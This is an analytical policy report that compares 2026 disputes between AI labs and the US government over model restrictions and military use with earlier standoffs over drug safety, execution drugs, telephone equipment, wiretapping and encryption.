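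OpenAI may have feared the government, but it slowed Astra's development under its own safety policy, so it may also have agreed with officials that such models needed care. The theory allows for both motives, which makes it realistic but also hard to refute. Ayres and Braithwaite call responsiveness an "attitude" rather than a clearly defined programme. Almost any mixture of requests and punishments can look responsive afterwards, so the 2026 cases illustrate the theory better than they test it.

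Parker's compliance trap is a plausible danger here. Both labs accept that a model with strong hacking abilities calls for some restraint, which gives officials a moral basis for their requests. But Anthropic considered the June controls a disproportionate response to a minor jailbreak. If officials keep restricting models over weaknesses that labs consider trivial, the labs may keep complying but work harder to weaken the government's powers. Technology leaders had already lobbied Trump over the June executive order, reportedly.

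Baldwin and Black's approach highlights another problem, which is that the government didn't act as a single player. In Scholz's model, one agency remembers what a firm did and responds to it. But in April 2026 the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic while other agencies were asking to use Mythos Preview. In June, Commerce restricted Fable 5 even though the government had helped test its safeguards before the launch. A lab that cooperates with one part of the government can't be confident that another part will reciprocate, which makes cooperating with any part less worthwhile.

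## What do drug-safety standoffs show?

Americans fought publicly over the safety of medicines long before AI models, so we know which of those disputes left lasting rules. The disputes over thalidomide and AIDS drugs ended with general rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still applies. In 2020, vaccine makers and the FDA held to a safety standard that the White House disliked. Since 2011, drugmakers have tried to keep their products out of executions. The execution dispute is the closest precedent for Anthropic's use limits because in both cases a supplier refuses to let a government use its product for a lawful purpose.

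### Thalidomide, 1960–62

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a German sedative already on sale in dozens of countries. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that her supervisors expected an easy case because the drug was only a sleeping pill.

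The law at the time dated from 1938. Congress passed it after a company killed people by selling a medicine dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze. A manufacturer had to show that a drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, approval was automatic. Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, all found gaps in Merrell's application, and she thought many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. She told Merrell within the 60 days that the application was incomplete. Merrell sent more material, which she also found inadequate.

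Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. Merrell's representative knew about the letter but hadn't mentioned it to her. She thought a drug that could do this to adults might also harm a fetus exposed to it for months, so she asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell offered a warning label but wouldn't do a study. It kept calling her, complained to her superior, and said it wanted the drug on sale before Christmas, the best season for sedatives.

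Kelsey's superiors backed her. At the end of November 1961, Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

Most Americans heard about this only on July 15, 1962, when the Washington Post put Kelsey on its front page. By then she had already used the 1938 law to keep thalidomide off the market. The publicity led to a change in that law, which had let companies hand out unapproved drugs for "investigation" with little supervision. The FDA had believed that Merrell was supplying thirty or forty doctors, but over a thousand had given the drug to as many as 20,000 patients. In FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian, John Swann, puts the number of American newborns with thalidomide's characteristic limb defects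 at about 17. About ten of those cases came from Merrell's supposed trial.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, and had proposed a bill requiring companies to prove their drugs effective as well as safe. His opponents gutted the bill at a meeting he didn't know about. A few weeks later one of his aides gave the Post the story, as the reporter, Morton Mintz, recalled in Nieman Reports' *Voyages of Discovery Into New Media*. Congress then passed a stronger version unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10.

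The 1962 amendments required companies to prove effectiveness with substantial evidence, tell the FDA before testing a drug on people, and get patients' consent. They also ended automatic approval. Only some of these changes responded to thalidomide. The drug was an effective sedative, and Congress required proof of effectiveness because that was already in Kefauver's bill. Congress dropped most of the provisions on price competition, which had been his original interest. The scandal gave Congress a reason to act, but most of what it enacted came from three years of hearings.

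*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* is harsher, calling the amendments a prime example of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It objects that they entrenched animal testing even though thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice. The complaint about testing is fair, but "panic" is a poor description of a bill that Kefauver had introduced the year before. Herder (2024), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, argues more usefully that telling this history through one terrible drug can hide the story of the institution. Kelsey could say no because a statute required Merrell to ask her, and because her superiors supported her under pressure.

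### AIDS drugs, 1987–92

In the 1980s the FDA defended the tighter limit, and patients wanted it loosened. Approval usually took three to seven years, longer than many people with AIDS could expect to live. In May 1987 the agency began to let desperately ill patients have some promising drugs before approval. According to the FDA, a deregulation task force led by Vice President George Bush endorsed the policy, so AIDS activists had allies in the administration who wanted less regulation for their own reasons.

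On October 11, 1988, at least a thousand activists tried to shut down the FDA's headquarters, and police arrested about 150 of them. Eight days later, the agency announced that it could let companies skip the final phase of testing for drugs against life-threatening illnesses. The interim rule took effect immediately, and the agency invited comments afterwards, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Requires Replication of Phase II Findings* (1988).

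The protest may have affected the plan's timing more than its content. In the Los Angeles Times article *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*, the FDA's commissioner says he had been working on the plan for four years, and a San Francisco doctor notes that the agency had already handled the AIDS drug AZT the same way. Some activists suspected the announcement was meant to help Bush's presidential campaign. But according to a history on the FDA's own website, the protest "pushed" the agency towards the rules that followed.

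The most important of those rules was accelerated approval, which the FDA adopted in December 1992. A company could now sell a drug for a serious illness based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. For AIDS drugs, this was usually the number of certain immune cells in a patient's blood. In return, the company had to run confirmatory trials after approval to show that patients actually did better. Leber, a senior FDA official, objected that the plan relied on "the speculations of experts" and was hard to reconcile with the evidence standard of 1962 (Pink Sheet's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent With FD&C Act*).

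Some of the activists soon came to a similar view. *Access Versus Answers* (Harrington, 1996) reports that Roche promised follow-up studies of ddC, the first drug the FDA officially released under the new rule, and never did them. In 1994, Harrington's organisation and three others asked the FDA not to invite an accelerated application for Roche's next AIDS drug, saquinavir, until there was agreement on how to test the whole class. Other activists were furious. But Roche doubled one of its trials to 3,000 patients, and Abbott ran a trial activists had designed, which found that its drug ritonavir halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS.

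Within six years, some of the people who had demanded faster approval were demanding better evidence. The published rule helped them because it stated what Roche had to provide in return for early access, so they could accuse the company of not providing it.

The trials have often been late since then. A study reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, covered 177 follow-up trials for approvals between 2012 and July 2021, and found that 54 percent missed their due date. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 166 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024 the results were:

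- 102 had converted to regular approval, after a median of 3.1 years.
- 30 had left the market, after a median of 3.8 years.
- 34 were still waiting.

Of the 102 that converted, only 34 had confirmatory trials showing that patients lived longer. Patients can benefit in other ways, but many took toxic drugs for years before anyone knew whether the drugs helped.

Early access has also extended lives. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months per patient.

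It took another scandal to fix some of the weaknesses. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after its outside advisers had voted against regular approval. Three of the advisers resigned, and Congress investigated. In late 2022 it gave the FDA power to require that confirmatory trials be under way before approval, and to withdraw drugs faster. Tibau and colleagues' data suggest that the first power matters, since drugs whose trials had already begun converted in a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 for the rest. (Some of that gap may exist because companies with promising drugs start their trials sooner.)

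Withdrawals have become more common and probably faster. The FDA withdrew approval for six cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and for 25 after that, though it had begun this push before the reform. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on sale for 30 months while its manufacturer contested the withdrawal under the old procedure. The cancer drug Pepaxto was withdrawn in seven months under the new one. But *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, by Dardouri and DiStefano, found that 24 trial requirements were still overdue in January 2026, seven of them by more than a year.

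Officials can also ignore a written procedure. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA's new leadership skipped the usual process of proposing withdrawal and demanded that Sarepta stop shipping Elevidys, its gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. Families protested, and the agency backed down for patients who could still walk. The Commerce Department's June directive on Fable 5 was similarly abrupt, and officials reversed it too. But Anthropic, unlike Sarepta's defenders, had no established procedure to cite and could only say that there should be one.

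### Covid vaccines, 2020

By late summer 2020, many people feared that President Trump would push the FDA to clear a Covid vaccine before the November election. The law let the agency authorise an unapproved product in an emergency if it "may be effective", a much lower standard than the one for ordinary approval.

On September 8, the chief executives of nine companies pledged to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a large Phase 3 trial had shown that their COVID-19 vaccine was safe and effective. Seven drug industry chiefs had published an open letter about political interference the week before, Dyer (2020) notes. The pledge set no penalty for breaking it and didn't specify how long companies should watch for side effects. It left the judgment on safety and efficacy to expert regulators, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Nine Pharma CEOs Sign Pledge of Scientific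 Integrity for COVID-19 Vaccines*.

The pledge was still useful because the front-runners signed it. Mezher (2020), in *Drugmakers, FDA try to build public confidence in COVID vaccine decisions*, describes these as AstraZeneca, Moderna, and the partners Pfizer and BioNTech. None of them could apply early to get ahead of the others without breaking a public promise. The administration would also have had trouble authorising a vaccine whose maker refused to apply. Audience costs made it harder for Anthropic and the Pentagon to compromise, but here they helped companies keep to a limit they all wanted.

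The FDA drafted guidance asking for a median of two months of safety follow-up after the final dose. The White House delayed it, and Trump said on September 23 that it sounded political and that he might not approve it. On October 6, the FDA published the two-month standard in documents for its outside advisers. The White House cleared the guidance the same day.

In practice, this ruled out an authorisation before the election. Pfizer said in mid-October that it wouldn't have enough safety data until the third week of November. It applied on November 20, and the FDA authorised its vaccine on December 11. The guidance wasn't legally binding and concerned one emergency, so it was less durable than the 1962 amendments. But it was public and applied to every manufacturer.

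Like Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, the vaccine makers wanted a tighter limit than the country's political leaders did. But the vaccine makers had two advantages that Anthropic lacked. A regulator was on their side, and their main competitors had made the same promise.

### Execution drugs, from 2011

No rule established whether a drugmaker could sell a medicine to a state and forbid its use in executions. State laws authorised lethal injection but didn't oblige any company to supply the drugs.

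In January 2011, Hospira, the only American manufacturer of an anaesthetic that most states used in executions, stopped making it. The company had planned to produce it in Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that none would be used in executions. That summer the Danish company Lundbeck restricted distribution of the main substitute, pentobarbital, to keep it out of prisons. Other manufacturers followed, often with contracts that barred wholesalers from selling their drugs for executions.

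Some states bought the drugs anyway, and the companies sued. In April 2017, the wholesaler McKesson said that the Arkansas prison system had bought a paralysing drug from it without disclosing the purpose. A judge barred the state from using the drug, but the state supreme court lifted the order a day later. Arkansas executed four men that month.

Drugmakers did better in Nevada. After its supply of one execution drug expired, the state chose the sedative midazolam as a replacement, according to Amnesty International (2021). It bought some from a wholesaler, Cardinal Health. The manufacturer, Alvogen, sued in July 2018, the day before Nevada was due to execute Scott Dozier, who had given up his appeals and wanted to die. In its complaint, quoted by Chemistry World, Alvogen said it had given the state a "clear and unambiguous prior warning" not to buy the drug directly or through a distributor.

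Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez halted the execution hours before it was scheduled. She accepted that Alvogen had a reasonable chance of proving damage to its business reputation, the ABA Journal reported. Fifteen other states backed Nevada on appeal and called the lawsuit part of a "guerilla war against the death penalty" (Fierce Pharma's *States say Alvogen lawsuit is part of a 'guerilla' war*).

In September, Gonzalez found that Nevada had known that the makers of all three drugs in its protocol prohibited this use, but she barred only Alvogen's midazolam. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, she did so because Alvogen's contract with Cardinal Health specifically ruled out such sales. So a company also needed to put the restriction in its contract with the reseller, even when the buyer knew about its announced policy.

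The ruling never became a precedent. Dozier killed himself in prison, and in 2019 the Nevada Supreme Court dismissed the appeals because no execution was scheduled and the state's midazolam was about to expire. Nevada eventually returned the expired drugs for a refund, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Drugmakers Drop Lawsuit as Nevada Returns Unused Execution Drugs*.

By then many states had found ways around the manufacturers. They passed laws that keep suppliers' identities secret, and bought from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order. Some also adopted methods that need no drugs. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025.

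If the companies mainly wanted to protect their reputations and keep their own products out of executions, they did fairly well. They also delayed some executions, but they did not stop states from executing people, and the public now knows less about the drugs involved.

### How far the execution cases resemble Anthropic's

In both the execution cases and Anthropic's dispute, the government wanted to do something lawful and argued that a supplier should not override the decisions of elected officials. The supplier objected that its product was unsuitable for the purpose, but Alvogen could not recall a vial from a prison, just as Anthropic could not switch off Claude Gov.

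One important difference is that Nevada acted without Alvogen's knowledge, and the state court found "bad faith" and "subterfuge", whereas the Pentagon was open about wanting Anthropic's restrictions removed. The Nevada ruling offers some support for holding a government to a restriction it knew about when it bought the product, but none for making a government accept a restriction to begin with.

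An execution is also much easier to detect than surveillance. A state has to schedule it and usually discloses the method, which is how Alvogen found out in time to sue. An agency that used a model to analyse Americans' location records would do so in secret, possibly for years, and the lab might never learn that it had a reason to go to court.

Retaliation is a bigger danger for an AI lab than for a drugmaker. A drugmaker that sells mostly to hospitals loses little if a prison stops buying a few vials. The Pentagon buys enough, directly and through its contractors, that exclusion can seriously hurt a supplier.

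A lab can train its model to refuse requests, an option a drugmaker lacks because midazolam sedates whoever receives it. However, the D.C. Circuit counted Claude's refusals against Anthropic.

The Pentagon managed without Claude after about seven months, so a frontier model may not be much harder for a government to replace than a drug. When one supplier refuses alone, it mostly changes where the customer buys, as Nevada's switch to midazolam also shows.

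### Why some limits lasted

The FDA's limits lasted largely because every manufacturer needed the agency's permission to sell. If Kelsey turned down thalidomide, Merrell couldn't take the application to a more lenient office, and after 1962 the same evidence standard applied to its competitors. The companies that opposed lethal injection lacked that control over the market because each could withhold only its own drug.

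Earlier drafting also mattered. Kefauver already had a bill, the FDA's commissioner said he had spent years working on faster approvals, and the agency had written its vaccine guidance before the White House gave way. Publicity lasted for weeks or months, long enough to pass or publish a text that already existed.

In those three disputes, the two sides broadly agreed about the goal. Nobody defended selling a sedative that deformed babies, and AIDS activists wanted effective drugs as much as the FDA did. The two sides disagreed about how much evidence to demand and how long to wait, and a rule can settle those questions by setting a number or requiring a type of trial. The drugmakers and the states, however, disagreed about whether the drugs should be used to execute people at all. That dispute also left lasting general rules, but these were secrecy laws that the states wrote to protect themselves.

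The 2026 disputes over model releases are more like the FDA cases in this respect, since labs and officials both want to keep powerful hacking tools away from criminals. Military use is harder to classify, though OpenAI's amended contract suggests that the Pentagon and a lab can agree on some wording about surveillance. Rules on purchased data could start from a bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2024 to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many of the records that worried Amodei. The bill stalled in the Senate.

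## What do telephone-network standoffs show?

For much of the twentieth century, makers of telephone equipment needed a competitor's permission to sell it. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran the country's long-distance network and most of its local service, supplied the telephones, and forbade customers to connect anyone else's. The dispute over this ban ended in a technical standard that any manufacturer could meet. Two later disputes concerned the government's access to calls. Congress settled one with a 1994 law on wiretapping, and the other, over surveillance after the September 11 attacks, stayed secret for four years.

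### AT&T's ban on outside equipment

AT&T claimed the right to cut off customers who attached any device "not furnished by the telephone company". Regulators accepted the ban for decades because they thought it was necessary for safe operation, since telephones send electrical signals into the network.

An early challenge came from the maker of the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby couldn't overhear the speaker. In 1948 the company complained about AT&T's ban on the device to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service. AT&T's only claim of physical harm was that the clumsy attachment would cause people to leave their phones off the hook. The FCC found this "largely conjectural", but in 1955 it upheld the ban because the cup muffled the user's voice.

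In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit overturned that decision. A customer could make the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and the muffling affected only the two people on the call. The court held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The court also thought it unfair that AT&T could sell equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a rival had to wait for the FCC's permission.

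The FCC then told AT&T to allow any device that did no harm, but AT&T's revised rules still excluded the Carterfone, a Texan invention that let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone. The operator placed an ordinary telephone handset in the cradle of the Carterfone, which relayed the conversation.

AT&T argued that because it was responsible for the network, it needed absolute control over every part of it. It also said that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. According to Temin, an economic historian, the FCC official Bernard Strassburg required the company to explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage the network. It couldn't do so convincingly. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC struck down the whole ban because it covered harmless and harmful devices alike. Telephone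 companies could still set reasonable technical standards and exclude equipment that caused actual harm.

AT&T required customers with outside equipment to connect through a protective box rented from AT&T, instead of setting such standards. *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), a Second Circuit ruling, describes two Atlanta hotels with the same brand of switchboard. Only the hotel that bought its switchboard directly from the manufacturer, rather than leasing it from AT&T, needed a box.

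### What the evidence on harm turned out to be

AT&T's worry had a technical basis. In the National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), an expert panel concluded that uncontrolled connection would be harmful, for example through hazardous voltages or overly strong signals. But the panel also found that engineers could specify these dangers precisely, so that either AT&T's boxes or a properly enforced certification programme would protect the network. The panel's acceptance of certification is more persuasive because its members included people from AT&T and its research arm, Bell Labs.

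Nobody could show that customers' own devices did much damage. State regulators feared that local rates would rise if AT&T lost equipment revenue. In 1973, after studying 1,523 cases of equipment trouble, they announced that customers' devices had hurt service. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between those devices and the telephone companies' own, according to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*.

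AT&T's chairman, John deButts, publicly opposed certification that autumn, warning of a "perhaps irreversible threat" to the network. Yet an internal AT&T report from 1971 had said it was "virtually impossible to cite cases of harm". A 1972 report to AT&T's management acknowledged that unauthorised equipment had been spreading for years, and the company still had no evidence that it had harmed anyone. This makes it less likely that cases were lacking only because the ban limited what people connected.

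These documents came out when Litton, a competitor, sued AT&T. The jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith and set damages at about $92 million, which the law then tripled. The Second Circuit upheld the verdict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia was more cautious in the government's separate antitrust case, *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co* (1981). Before AT&T had presented its defence, the court noted "many suggestions" that inferior equipment could cause harm, but found no evidence that the harm was serious enough to justify the boxes. The hazard was probably real but much too small to justify the ban.

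### From a ban to a standard

In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme that made the boxes unnecessary for approved equipment. It identified four harms:

- electrical hazards to telephone company workers
- damage to telephone company equipment
- malfunctions in billing equipment
- worse service for anyone other than the device's user and the person on the other end of the call

Once a manufacturer showed that an equipment model met technical specifications designed to prevent these harms, telephone companies had to let customers connect it. The rules mostly did not cover product quality, and they also applied to AT&T's own equipment.

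According to the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000), the first specifications came largely from the telephone companies' internal standards, because hardly anyone else had the expertise. So the FCC used AT&T's knowledge of the hazards but no longer let it decide whose equipment was safe. Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the programme and lost. In *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the Fourth Circuit described them as trying to preserve the companies' "private lawmaking authority" over independent manufacturers.

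The detailed rules fell behind the technology, and the FCC had to grant waivers for products such as those providing fast internet access over telephone lines. It handed the technical criteria to an industry council in its *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001). The basic requirement has survived, and FCC paperwork from 2026 still says that equipment must be approved or connected through protective circuitry.

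Officials restricting AI releases could copy the FCC's method of naming the harm, publishing a test for it and admitting anyone who passes. The Commerce Department had no such test when it restricted Fable 5, but Anthropic and other companies are drafting a jailbreak scoring system that could become the start of one. The test would need to apply to those companies too, as the telephone rules applied to AT&T, because established labs could also use safety claims to keep out rivals.

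The comparison is weaker in two respects. AT&T had a monopoly, so changing one company's rules opened most of the country's network. An order to Anthropic doesn't affect OpenAI's models or Chinese ones. The telephone network was also a stable technology, so a voltage that was dangerous one year was still dangerous the next. AI models gain new abilities every few months, and their safeguards must withstand people who keep looking for ways around them. A test as detailed as the FCC's could be out of date before officials finished writing it.

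### The 1994 wiretapping law

By the early 1990s the FBI feared that digital switches and features such as call forwarding would defeat court-approved wiretaps. In 1992 it proposed a law requiring network operators to build in access, but found no sponsor in Congress. It later returned with better evidence, and the House Judiciary Committee's 1994 report on the eventual bill mentions 183 instances in which federal, state or local agencies had run into technical problems. The agencies had reported these problems themselves, but AT&T had never produced comparable evidence for its ban.

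Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) that October. The act divides the work among three bodies:

- **Congress** states the capability. A carrier must be able to isolate a target's communications, identify who is calling whom, and deliver both to the government, while protecting the privacy of everyone else.
- **Industry** writes the technical standard. A carrier that follows a published industry standard is treated as complying with the law.
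- **The FCC** settles disputes. A government agency or any other person can ask it to replace a deficient standard, and it must consider privacy and the cost to telephone customers.

The act doesn't let law enforcement dictate a particular design or veto a new service. It also leaves most encryption alone, which became the subject of separate disputes.

The Telecommunications Industry Association published a standard in 1997. The FBI thought it was too narrow and asked the FCC to add nine capabilities, known as the "punch list". Privacy advocates objected that the standard already went too far because it gave police the location of mobile phones. In 1999 the FCC kept the location requirement and granted six of the FBI's nine requests. One of the six gave police the digits a person dials after a call connects, which can include a bank account number.

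Carriers and privacy groups challenged four of the six additions, and the D.C. Circuit threw out all four in *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2000) because the FCC had not adequately explained why the statute covered them or how it had weighed privacy and cost. The court upheld the location requirement. In 2002 the FCC restored the four it had lost with a fuller explanation, so the rules changed little. But the challengers had a published standard to attack, a statute to measure it against and a court that would hear them, while a lab that disagrees with the classified threshold in Trump's June 2026 order has none of these.

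In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. Congress had exempted "information services", but the FCC relied on a clause covering services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service. The D.C. Circuit upheld the extension 2–1 in 2006. Regulators could therefore apply a law written around a capability to a technology that barely existed when Congress passed it, though only through a contested reading of the text.

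### The security cost of built-in access

In 2024, investigators discovered that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several American telephone companies. That November, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

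The public evidence doesn't show that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, and they might have stolen much of the same data without CALEA. But a system that collects the communications of people under investigation is an attractive target, and the company running it has to defend it for as long as it exists. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against such intrusions. It reversed the ruling that November, after a change of leadership.

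AI limits that depend on remote access carry a similar risk. OpenAI's control of the filters on the Pentagon's models lets it stop a forbidden use, but an intruder who gained that control might change what the models refuse. The detailed user logs in the White House's reported framework would also be worth stealing. Claude Gov avoids some of this danger because Anthropic cannot access the deployed system.

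CALEA's division of labour could work for AI if Congress could state the required capability. Telephone companies had carried out wiretaps for decades, so legislators could describe what they wanted in a few sentences. It is much harder to specify a model that helps people repair software flaws but won't help them exploit the same flaws. CALEA also relies on the carrier controlling the equipment, and nobody has that control over an open model once a developer has released it.

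### Qwest and the surveillance that stayed secret

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international communications without warrants and to collect telephone and internet records in bulk. The agency needed telephone companies' help, which federal law already restricted. To help intercept calls, a company generally needed a court order or a written certification, usually from the Attorney General, that no warrant was necessary. Customers could sue a company that helped unlawfully.

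The government sent the companies letters instead of court orders. A 2007 report by the Senate Intelligence Committee says every letter told the company the President had authorised the activity. All but one said the Attorney General had found it lawful; the exception, which covered less than 60 days, cited the White House counsel instead.

USA Today reported in May 2006 that Qwest, the main local telephone company in 14 mostly western states, had refused to give the NSA call records without a court's approval. According to the newspaper, the NSA suggested that Qwest might lose classified contracts as a result. A lawyer for Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, confirmed the refusal. Nacchio later claimed, while defending himself against insider-trading charges, that the government had retaliated by withholding work. A jury convicted him of insider trading in 2007, and no court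 established whether his claim about retaliation was true.

The newspaper reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had cooperated, but later said it couldn't confirm that Verizon and BellSouth had contracted to supply records in bulk. As a result, it was still uncertain years afterwards which companies had taken part.

Qwest's refusal may have protected its own customers' records, but the programme continued with other companies' help. Customers couldn't reward Qwest or leave its competitors, because they didn't know the government had asked for records. The New York Times revealed the warrantless interception only in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request.

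Dozens of lawsuits followed. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, supplied documents about a room in San Francisco where, he said, the company copied internet traffic for the NSA. In July 2006 a federal judge in San Francisco let one of the lawsuits, *Hepting v. AT&T*, proceed even though the government said the case would expose state secrets.

Congress ended the cases against the companies with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. Courts had to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified either that the company hadn't helped or that it had received written assurance that the President had authorised the programme and that it was lawful. A judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certification, but could do so in secret. The California court dismissed the cases in 2009, the Ninth Circuit upheld the law in 2011, and no court decided whether the companies had acted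 illegally.

Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had trusted official assurances during an emergency, and that secrecy rules kept them from defending themselves. Those are reasonable arguments for not bankrupting them. But immunity also left a company that had insisted on a court order no better off than those that hadn't, and worse off if Nacchio was telling the truth. That gives the next company to receive such a letter less reason to question it.

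The 2008 act also gave surveillance of foreigners abroad a firmer legal basis and required a court to review the procedures each year. Exposure therefore led to a general rule, but that rule permitted much of what the government had been doing.

Publicity made it harder for Anthropic and the Pentagon to compromise, but Qwest's experience suggests that a lab could also lose by keeping such a dispute quiet. Judge Lin could examine Hegseth's posts, Michael's memo and the negotiators' emails. If the Pentagon had simply stopped awarding Anthropic work without giving a reason, the company would have had trouble proving retaliation, and other labs might never have learned what it had refused.

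Telephone companies, however, had to take an active part in the surveillance because the calls ran through their equipment. Qwest knew what the NSA wanted and could withhold it, whereas an agency using a model on its own systems doesn't need to ask the lab for each new use. A statute also supported Qwest's position, since the company wanted the government to follow the existing procedure for obtaining records, while Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to give up uses that the law allowed.

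## What do encryption standoffs show?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The 1994 wiretapping law did not cover most encryption, so officials looked for other ways to reach encrypted data. In the 1990s the US government promoted a chip that gave it a spare key. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple help unlock a phone, and in 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to keep access to its customers' data. Only the 1990s dispute has produced a general rule on encryption, which officials had resisted for most of the decade.

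### The Clipper chip and export controls, 1993–2000

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls from an ordinary telephone. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and the NSA hurriedly designed a substitute, the Clipper chip. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs at the time, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government persuaded AT&T to use the chip and agreed to buy many of the new devices.

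The chip relied on "key escrow", in which somebody keeps a spare key and releases it only under set conditions. It was meant to work like this:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret "unit key". Two government agencies each held one component of that key, which was useless without the other.
2. When two Clipper devices connected, they agreed on a temporary "session key" to encrypt the call.
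3. The chip also sent a 128-bit block of data for the police. The block contained the serial number, a copy of the session key locked with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum (a short code for detecting errors or tampering). A "family key" common to all the devices encrypted the whole block.
4. The receiving chip tested the checksum and refused to decrypt the call if the block was invalid.
5. Police with authority to tap the call recorded it along with the block. They used the family key to read the serial number and asked the two agencies for their components. Together these made up the unit key, which unlocked the session key and so the call.

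The two agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury, according to a government statement circulated by Godwin (1994).

Nobody had to use Clipper, but the government had leverage through export law, which treated encryption as a munition. A company could sell strong encryption at home but needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad, and officials made clear that they wouldn't license products they couldn't break. They offered Clipper as strong encryption that companies could export.

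NIST asked for comments before adopting the system as a voluntary federal standard. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) records that nearly all of the 298 responses from industry and individuals opposed it, though the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected 225 of them. Some doubted that criminals would choose encryption that the police could open. Others objected that the cipher was secret. NIST replied that publishing it would let people build devices that used the cipher without the escrow feature. It approved the standard in February 1994 with a few technical changes.

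That spring, Blaze found a way to avoid the escrow feature using the government's own hardware. A receiving chip couldn't verify that the copy of the session key in the block was genuine, because it didn't have the sender's unit key. It could only test the checksum, which had 65,536 possible values, so Blaze could try random blocks on his own device until one passed. The other device would accept that block and decrypt the message, but a wiretapper would recover nothing because the block contained no usable key. The search took about 40 minutes on his test card, which was too slow for a phone call but not for email.

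The New York Times put the flaw on its front page. In *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994), the agency insisted that the system had met its "basic design objective" and that its use was voluntary.

Clipper soon faded, but the export controls remained, and officials began offering easier exports to companies that built in some form of escrow. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by an expert committee, advised against pushing escrow so hard. It said the government should first try escrow on its own communications, and should never ban any form of encryption inside the country. It recommended relaxing export controls gradually but keeping some, to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust. It also warned that the existing controls might help foreign competitors grow.

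Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had clearance to see classified evidence, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy reasonably without it. Their conclusion weakens the case for keeping the White House's AI framework unpublished.

Meanwhile the mathematician Daniel Bernstein had sued over the rule that he needed a licence to post his encryption program's source code online. A district court held in 1996 that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking). In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that a licensing system for speech must have a short time limit and a speedy appeal in which the censor has to justify itself, according to RCFP's *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. But in September the court withdrew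 the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government changed its rules before that panel could decide.

Under the new rules, which took effect in January 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a one-time government review. Exporters of publicly available source code generally only had to notify the government. Exports to a few countries remained prohibited.

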